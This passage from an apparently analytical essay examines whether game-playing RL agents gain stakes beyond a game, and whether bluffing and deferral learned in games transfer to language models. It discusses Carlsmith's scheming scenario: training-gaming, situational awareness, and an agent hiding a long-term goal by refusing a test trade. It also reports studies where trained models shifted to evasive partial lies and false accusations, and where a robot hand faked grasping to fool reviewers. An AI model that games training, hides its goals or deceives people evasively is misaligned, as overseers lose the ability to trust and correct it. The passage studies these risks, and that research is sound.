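| Stops bluffing when the pot is already won | Deception, if its bluffs regularly mislead opponents | Deception, if the opponent wrongly believes the hand is strong |
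| Plays a stored strategy and keeps bluffing | Deception, under the same condition | Not deception by the finished program |
| Either program, against an opponent who knows how often it bluffs | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because both definitions require a false belief. At equilibrium in this example, one third of the bets are bluffs. An opponent who knows this will put the chance of a strong hand at two thirds after every bet, which is correct on average even though some of the hands are worthless. A fold doesn't prove that the opponent was fooled either. Calling risks 100 to win 200, so a player should fold even if they put the chance of a bluff at 30%.

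## Why the agent's stake ends with the game

The training of Libratus and Pluribus gives them no reason to lose chips in one hand to win more in a later one. Likewise, the training of the other seven systems gives them no reason to lose one game to do better in a later one. In both cases, the learning target includes nothing that happens after the last move of the hand or game.

### The last move

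During a game, the target for a decision usually includes an estimate of what will follow. At the end, nothing follows. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching cars agile driving, writes a common form of the target as

y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated return from taking action a′ in the next situation, s′. c is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. A collision ends the episode in the driving example, as checkmate does in chess. Suppose γ is 1 and the best estimate for the next situation is 0.4. In the middle of a chess game, r is 0, so the target is 0.4. After a winning move, r is +1 and c is 1, so the target is +1, whatever the network estimates for the next game.

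The next game starts afresh. O'Reilly's *Episodic and continuous tasks* gives the example of a racing game, in which each race begins from the same initial state regardless of where the player finished the last one.

Designers can also stop an episode early for convenience. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a common mistake to treat such a cut-off as a real ending. If the task would have continued, the training target should still include the estimated value of what would have followed. OpenAI Five's training included this estimate at the end of each 34-second segment. The same technique could carry value from one game to the next, but the designers of these systems stopped adding up rewards at the end of each game or hand.

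### Two hands, separate and joined

Suppose a program plays two hands of poker against the same opponent. In the first hand it can make a careless bluff that the opponent is likely to catch. The bluff costs 1 chip on average, but the opponent then calls more often, which earns the program 5 extra chips in the second hand. (The payoffs are invented.) The program makes this bluff with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)),

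where θ is an adjustable parameter. Raising θ makes the bluff more likely, at the rate dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

If each hand is its own episode, the bluff changes the expected return of the first hand by −p. The gradient is

d(−p)/dθ = −p(1 − p),

which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. Training therefore lowers θ, and the bluff becomes rare. If the two hands form one episode, the bluff changes the expected return by −p + 5p = 4p, and the gradient is

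d(4p)/dθ = +4p(1 − p).

Now training raises θ, and the bluff becomes common. This still holds with discounting if the later chips keep more than a fifth of their weight.

One might object that the program still receives the 5 chips when the hands are separate episodes, so training might strengthen the whole policy that led to them. Carlsmith (2023) considers a similar objection in *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether advanced AI systems might perform well in training to gain power later. He concludes that the objection fails for at least some learning algorithms, but is unsure of the details.

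A short calculation answers it for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. After each episode, REINFORCE changes θ in proportion to the return multiplied by the derivative of log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the action taken. The derivative is 1 − p for the bluff and −p for the alternative. Suppose the second hand offers the same choice. By then the opponent is already calling more often, so the program collects the 5 chips whichever action it takes. On average they change θ in proportion to

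5 × [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p)] = 0.

The extra chips strengthen both actions, and the effects cancel. With p = 1/2, the first hand's choice has these average effects on θ:

| Part of the payoff | Each hand is an episode | Both hands are one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 chip in the first hand | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gain of 5 chips in the second hand | 0 | +1.25 |
| Total | −0.25 | +1.00 |

### Selection across a population

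Other algorithms lack this cancellation, and a designer may add a second layer of training that rewards later effects. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested both possibilities with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
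|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent's own updates were based only on the present reward. An algorithm passed the test if its agents mostly defected.

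REINFORCE passed the test. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. The selection step depended on the next reward, even though the agents' individual updates still did not.

Krueger and colleagues found evidence for two explanations, one of which is that selection can operate over a longer period than the updates. When they replaced the selection step with an outer layer of REINFORCE, agents again cooperated if that layer maximised the total reward over several steps, but not if the total covered only one step.

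The other explanation is that an agent's behaviour is correlated across steps. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward when selection happens. This can favour cooperation even when selection happens after every step.

Correlation can also distort Q-learning's estimates of the average reward for each action. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time without any selection step. The researchers had fixed the first state as cooperation and given each agent one artificial memory of being punished for defecting. Without such a start, the agents always learned to defect.

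Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent arrived next. In most settings, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. But with ten agents and selection after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy also failed in a separate simulation of news recommendation.

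Such an incentive can arise in a game-playing program only if something carries over from one game to the next, as the previous action did in the experiment. In chess, the pieces return to their starting squares, but changes to the players' networks may carry over. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 StarCraft agents that each play 100 games, learning as they go, and designers who keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that tried risky openings might lose more of the early games, learn more from them and win the last one. Selection would then favour early losses, even though the agent's own updates penalised them.

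Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than the updates in many cases. Choosing one agent out of 1,000 provides at most about 10 bits of information, while each agent's own games can change its parameters many times.

### Opponents that learn

In self-play, the moves an agent makes in one game slightly change the opponents it faces later. If AlphaZero wins a training game with a new sacrifice, the game becomes training data for the network that plays both sides, and later opponents may defend better. The training update does not reward or penalize a move for this effect on future opponents.

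Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call an agent that learns this way a naive learner. It adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. Their alternative, LOLA, maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, V₂ is the opponent's expected return, and η is the size of the step. The step depends on how the first agent plays, so the gradient gains an extra term,

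(∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂Δθ₂/∂θ₁).

The first factor measures how much a change in the opponent affects the agent's results, and the second measures how the agent's play alters that change. A LOLA agent can therefore accept a worse result now if the opponent will learn something from it that helps the agent later.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other player −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, so they nearly always defected, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for the naive learners. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action.

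Both kinds of agent counted rewards from later rounds with the same discount factor of 0.96, so the difference came from taking account of the opponent's learning, not from a longer horizon within the match. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and its opponent −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other.

This version of LOLA needs access to the opponent's parameters and considers only one learning step. It also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is wrong when two LOLA agents play each other.

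*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) avoids these requirements by treating each whole game as a single step of a larger game, with the game's return as the reward for that step. *Leading the Pack* (2023) describes this training, in which the shaping agent plays a series of games against an opponent that updates after each one. The agent remembers the earlier games but updates its own parameters only when the series is over, to maximise the total reward.

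This is the poker example with the games joined together. A loss in the first game is weighed against gains in later ones, so training can reinforce the play that led to it. How agents behave with this longer stake depends on whom they train against. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), agents trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two shaping agents trained together learn to reciprocate.

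Language models can learn to shape opponents too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaping agent did better than its opponent in every game tested, including matching pennies, which works like the earlier coin-guessing game. An agent with a stake across games can therefore gain an advantage even in a zero-sum game, provided the opponent is still learning. AlphaZero, Pluribus, DeepNash and the other systems were not trained for this.

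### Goals that reach beyond the episode

So far an episode has meant whatever unit the designers chose. Carlsmith calls this the *intuitive episode*, and distinguishes it from the *incentivised episode*, the period after an action within which training directly penalises a system for ignoring that action's consequences. If training runs from January to the end of June, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because no update can respond to anything that happens after June.

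The incentivised episode can be longer or shorter than the episode the designers define. Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers may call each day an episode, but if training leads the agent to give the points away, the incentivised episode is longer than a day. Krueger and colleagues' experiment shows why one has to examine the training method to find out how long the incentivised episode is. AlphaZero's updates depend on the result of a single game, so both episodes are one game long.

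Carlsmith is mainly concerned with goals that extend beyond the incentivised episode. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that wants as many coins as possible in that time may collect the same number during it as an agent that wants as many as possible ever. Training would then not favour the shorter-term goal.

He describes two routes to such goals. In one, the longer goal arises by itself, because goals do not necessarily come with time limits. An agent rewarded for solving maths problems in five minutes might learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal would still apply after the five minutes ended. Training penalises the goal only if it reduces reward, for example if the agent spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges others to solve the problem.

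On the other route, training lengthens an agent's goal because a longer goal improves performance. An agent that knows it is in training and wants something beyond the episode may decide to score well now so that training leaves its goal unchanged. If it scores better than an agent with a short-term goal, the updates may favour the longer goal. Carlsmith calls scoring well for this kind of reason *training-gaming*. He doubts that small parameter changes could easily produce it, since each change would have to improve the reward and a slightly longer goal might not, but he does not rule it out.

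### What a game-playing agent lacks

Training-gaming requires what Carlsmith calls *situational awareness*. The system must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. AlphaZero's network receives chess positions, which contain no information about training. In principle, a network can store facts in its parameters that are absent from its inputs. But knowing about gradient descent would not help AlphaZero find better chess moves, so there is no evident reason for training to produce that knowledge.

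Cicero is a harder case because its language model learned from human conversations and could write about life outside the game, as when it invented a girlfriend. But its planning step covers only the current game. Even if the language model had learned something about training processes, there is no obvious way for that knowledge to give the planner a goal beyond that game.

A program's goal could come to extend beyond the current game without the program knowing anything about training. For a chess program, "win this game" and "win as many games as possible" recommend the same moves, as long as no move affects later games. Match records therefore cannot show which goal the program has, and training does not penalise the longer one. But the two goals would differ for the network only if it represented other games, and nothing in its input or reward favours doing so.

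Carlsmith thinks longer-term goals may be more likely when a system measures time differently from the calendar time over which training rewards it. For example, a personal assistant might measure time in keystrokes while its user takes days to reply. This mismatch is less likely in board games, because the rules define when the game ends and no positions follow.

Carlsmith thinks AlphaStar plausibly has goals to some extent, since it adapts to varied situations in ways that reliably help it win, but he also regards it as brittle. To play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power, it would need situational awareness and a much stronger form of goal-directedness than it has. This judgement is based on how AlphaStar behaves, not on an experiment on its network.

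The poker derivation supports the claim that training gives an agent no reason to care about later games, at least for algorithms that work like REINFORCE and have no outer layer of selection. It does not follow that the agent doesn't care about them. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur incidentally. For example, a poker program that bluffs often may lead its opponents to call more in later hands, even though its training never rewarded that effect.

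Researchers could study the agent itself by linking two chess games, so that a player who gives up a pawn in the first starts the second with an extra rook. AlphaZero's network, as built, has no input that could represent the link, so it could not consider the rook when deciding whether to give up the pawn. The missing input is stronger evidence than the reward function alone that AlphaZero has no stake in the next game.

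The same test would be less conclusive for a system that knew it was in training. Carlsmith suggests offering an agent the chance to give up coins in the present episode for more coins later, then penalising it if it accepts. Before the agent has situational awareness, this can expose a goal that extends beyond the episode and train it away. Once it has that awareness, an agent with such a goal might refuse the trade to keep the goal hidden.

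## Whether what is learned in games carries over to other tasks

A game-playing agent has nothing to gain or lose after the game ends, but its training method is not specific to one game. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm. It learned to sacrifice pieces, and DeepNash learned to bluff, without anyone programming those tactics. In Stratego, the game DeepNash plays, the reward can come hundreds of moves after the decision it reinforces.

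The argument for carryover is that if general methods can discover the delayed payoffs of sacrifice and bluffing in games from the final result alone, they should also discover delayed payoffs in any other task that rewards a final result. A system trained to complete long projects might then learn to accept early losses or mislead people whenever this raised its final score, even if its designers never thought of it.

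The argument that learning in games carries over to other tasks combines two claims. One is that the training method carries over, so an agent trained on a new task will learn to pursue delayed payoffs there. The other is that habits carry over, so an agent trained on games will wait or bluff in tasks that never rewarded either. The method could work for every task even if agents never carried a habit from a game to another task.

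### What the games supplied

In games, the method had fixed rules, a perfect simulator, millions of complete games, a clear result, an opponent like the learner, and a known end. Other tasks may lack these.

Some game-playing systems have been trained under rules that changed between games. OpenAI kept training its Dota agent through ten months of changes to the game. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 29 families of games with 163 variations in rules or size, such as a ban on opening in the centre. The models got better at other reasoning tasks, although the researchers did not look for sacrifices or bluffs. Within each game, however, the rules stayed the same. If they changed unpredictably during a game, a sacrifice that took 200 moves to bring an advantage would succeed less reliably, and training would reinforce it less.

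A program can also choose its moves without a perfect simulator. AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules to work out each new position, but its successor MuZero searches with a learned model of the game (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*). DeepNash doesn't search at all. But all three practised in exact copies of their games, where losing did no harm. The network that learned StarCraft production had no such practice and instead learned by imitating human players in recorded games.

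AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games. Language models can learn from far fewer because they have already learned from text. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three games in which some players hide their roles. They first had it imitate winning players, then used reinforcement learning on about 52,000 games, which raised its win rate from 57% to 81%. Even so, nobody could attempt a year-long project that many times unless a computer could simulate it.

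Winning or losing a game does not always teach a model much. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only when its side won one of six hidden-role games. In Werewolf, where villagers try to vote out the werewolves among them, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 out of 1 and then fell back to 0.38. In Avalon it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. A villager may reason well and still lose because the others vote badly, so the result is a poor measure of any one player's decisions. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for identifying the hidden teams in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. Their preprint includes some unfinished runs, so the figures may change.

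He and colleagues had more success with rewards for winning. They started with imitation, then played each deal of roles eight times and compared the results, which removes some of the luck of the deal. A system can therefore learn delayed payoffs from a noisy result if the training method reduces the noise. A result that measures the wrong thing is a different problem. The robot hand mentioned earlier learned to look as if it had grasped a ball because its reviewers' approval was a poor measure of grasping.

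The learner does not need an opponent like itself. The Sokoban agent had no opponent, and He and colleagues trained their model against a fixed, stronger one. When they tried self-play instead, training collapsed after about 90 updates. But the deceptive play their model learned seems to have worked mainly against its training opponent. In the hidden roles, such as the werewolf, reinforcement learning raised its win rate against that opponent from 51.9% after imitation to 74.4%, while its win rate against a model it had not trained against stayed at 37.5%. Its gains in the honest roles did carry over to the new opponent, against which its win rate rose from 40.8% to 57.2%.

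An agent also doesn't need to know when a task will end. Chess and Dota players don't know in advance which move or minute will be their last. Discounting makes learning possible even in tasks that never end, because it keeps the return finite. The end of a game matters more for limiting the agent's stake than for making delayed payoffs learnable.

So none of the six conditions is necessary, which supports the claim about the method. But each of these systems relaxed only some of the conditions. A long project with people may lack most of them at once, and no system described here has learned long-delayed payoffs in such a setting. Meeting most of the conditions did not guarantee success either, since Han and colleagues found that their StarCraft agents settled on early attacks.

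### From games to mathematics

Researchers cannot test whether the specialised agents' habits carry over to other tasks, because the agents' networks accept only input from their own games. Researchers have therefore turned to language models, which can play a game in text and then take other tests.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and the only reward came at the end: +1, 0 or −1. The training used REINFORCE with the adjusted reward

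A = R − b,

where R is the result and b is a running average of the model's results in that game and that seat. Suppose the model averages +0.3 when it moves first at tic-tac-toe. A win from that seat then counts as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3, so training doesn't credit the model for the advantage of moving first. Every turn in a game receives the same A, so an early bluff gets as much credit as the last bet.

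The models then took eight tests, six in mathematics and two in general knowledge and reasoning. As a control, the researchers trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
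| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had learned from text but had little or no training in answering questions, made the large gains. The other two models gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to work through a problem and give an answer in the right form. Results in an unfamiliar dice game also suggest this. Qwen3-4B-Base won 0.2% of its games, while every game-trained version won at least 97.6%, as did a standard version trained to follow instructions but without the game training.

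Training on Kuhn's poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, nearly the full gain. Good play in that game includes bluffs and slow-plays, but the researchers looked for other patterns in the model's written reasoning. Late in training, it worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, and calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These figures are consistent with reasoning habits transferring from games to mathematics, but they don't show that the habits caused the higher scores.

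Liu and colleagues also trained against fixed opponents. Training against a random opponent led to collapse, while training against fixed language models helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. By contrast, a study by He and colleagues found that training was more stable with a fixed opponent. The two studies used different games and training methods, so neither shows which kind of opponent is better in general.

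### Does winning teach habits that only help in the game?

Rewarding a model only for winning can reinforce reasoning that doesn't carry over to other tasks. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one poker player who folds a low card because a bet usually means strength, and another who lists the possible cases and compares their expected values. If both win, the reward reinforces both kinds of reasoning equally, but only the second is useful in mathematics.

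Their method changes the adjusted reward to

A′ = A · φ + 0.2ψ.

Here φ runs from 0, for reasoning tied to the game, to 1, for reasoning in general terms. The second score, ψ, runs from −1 to +1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. GPT-4 assigns both scores. When ψ = 0, a win (A = 1) counts in full if it came from general reasoning and counts for nothing if it came from a game-specific rule of thumb. Oddly, the same weighting applies to losses (A = −1), so general reasoning receives the full penalty and a rule of thumb receives none.

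The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. The model's score on a programming test rose by about 10 points to 77.9%. On another competition it scored 60%, compared with 50% before training and 45% in the researchers' own run of Liu and colleagues' method.

These findings suggest that rewarding general reasoning helps, but they only partly support the claim that rewarding final results alone teaches game-specific habits. Human raters scored how abstract the models' reasoning was, from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48, the model rewarded only for results 3.24, and Feng and colleagues' model 4.06. Training on results alone therefore also made the reasoning more general. The main ablation removes ψ and keeps φ, so it does not isolate the part of the method meant to discourage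 game-specific habits.

### More games and recorded searches

Training on a wide variety of games might teach broader habits than training on a few. Li and colleagues had a language model write new games, and a second model programmed them independently to check that the code matched the rules. A large model then played the games against itself, and smaller models imitated it before starting their own self-play.

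Imitating a large model's play in games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play raised it further to 64.9%. But imitating the same large model on ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text, gave 60.8%, so most of the gain from imitation did not depend on games. For a model from Mistral, the ordinary problems worked better than games, giving 53.7% compared with 47.9%. With the number of recorded games held constant, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%. With all 29 families, the benefit of adding more recorded games levelled off after about 1,000.

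Molfetta and colleagues tested something closer to delayed payoff. They trained programs that use search on four board games, recorded which moves the search preferred, and turned the records into written comparisons of moves and their consequences. They then trained a language model that could not see these comparisons, bringing its word probabilities closer to those of a fixed version that could. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%.

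The control was a simple hand-written player that did no searching. When it supplied the moves, the average still reached 33.9%, so search accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points. Two other models showed no real gain in mathematics, as Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on went from 74.9% to 75.0% and a Llama model went from 19.5% to 19.2%. The written comparisons also extend only a short way ahead, covering the chosen move, at most one alternative and, where available, one reply by the opponent.

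These four studies measure mathematics, general reasoning, play in new games and, in Feng and colleagues' case, programming. None tests whether a model becomes more likely to give up a gain now for a larger one later. A better mathematics score could come from more careful calculation without any change in how the model trades off present and future gains.

### Deception outside the game

Liu and colleagues tested their models on *Truth and Deception*, a game that was not part of training. Qwen3-4B-Base won 49.6% of games before training and 84.0% after training on all three training games. Training only on Kuhn poker, which involves bluffing, raised the win rate to 81.6%, and training only on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information, raised it to 79.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have little to do with learning to bluff.

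He and colleagues also tested their model in conversations outside games. They used 290 dialogues from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known product fault.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning players | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates for winning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
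| After 240 updates for winning | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Rewarding wins reduced outright falsehoods by 15.9 percentage points between the imitation stage and the last update (95% interval 9.3 to 22.5). Partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose by about as much. The share of truthful answers did not change significantly.

The same shift took place inside the games. Players in hidden roles told fewer lies that the record of the game could disprove, but more often accused players they knew to be innocent (in 22% of speeches after imitation and 40% after 240 updates). It is therefore plausible that the model learned to avoid claims others could check and carried that habit outside the games. However, He and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained the same way on something other than hidden-role games, so reinforcement learning in general might have produced the shift. A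 single language model, GPT-6-Luna, both played the human and judged the answers. By 240 updates, the trained model had also started to overfit, and its speech in unfamiliar games sometimes made no sense.

On a wider set of 17 games, the trained models' ratings in the bluffing games also did not change significantly. The models did improve in hidden-role games and, at two of the three model sizes, in bargaining.

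Evidence of transfer into games suggests that models can have the same disposition in games and in other settings. *Four Bridges* (2026) introduces a game in which all eight tested models sometimes deceived, at an average rate of 73%. Two methods for making models more honest, both developed elsewhere, also reduced deception in this game. *Four Bridges* speculates that training gives models dispositions that appear wherever the incentives are similar. The result makes it more believable that deception could carry over from games to other tasks, but does not test whether it does.

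*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that deceptive strategies generalised better than honest ones among self-evolving agents. The tests were in other competitive environments, where deception may still be rewarded, so the results do not show that agents would deceive without such an incentive.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that deception learned in games is likely to carry over to other tasks. It discusses a model of deception for hidden-role games that works only with a fixed set of players, identifiable roles and opponents who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also discusses Solly, an agent that learned to play the bluffing game Liar's Poker by the same kind of method as DeepNash. The paper argues that ordinary deception lacks the structure these agents depend on. This argument is convincing for specialised agents, but much less so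 for a language model, which can use the same words in a game and in a conversation with a customer.

### Waiting for a larger reward

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the usual test of deferral in language models, which offers a choice between rewards of different sizes at different delays. The choices show how steeply the model discounts later rewards. For example, a model that is indifferent between $100 now and $125 in a year values a reward a year away at 0.8 times the same reward now.

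*EconEvals* (2025) uses questions about choosing between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one to estimate the interest rate implied by a model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that GPT-4o's choices, like people's, closely fit a hyperbolic curve. But the answers can be too erratic to interpret. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the later reward grew or the delay shrank. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) adapts the psychology experiments in which children could wait for a larger treat.

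No one appears to have published an experiment that gave a model any of these tests before and after training on games. There is also no strong reason to expect a large effect from the training described here. Liu and colleagues' models received no reward until the end of a game, so they never had to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later.

A better experiment would train one copy of a model on games that offer this choice, and another copy on games of the same length in which taking the early reward is always best. Both would then take the tests of deferral and a non-game task in which early effort brings a later benefit. If the first copy waited more often than the second, and only when waiting brought a larger reward, that would be evidence that it had learned to weigh delayed gains in general. If it waited even when waiting brought nothing, it would have carried over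 only a habit of waiting.
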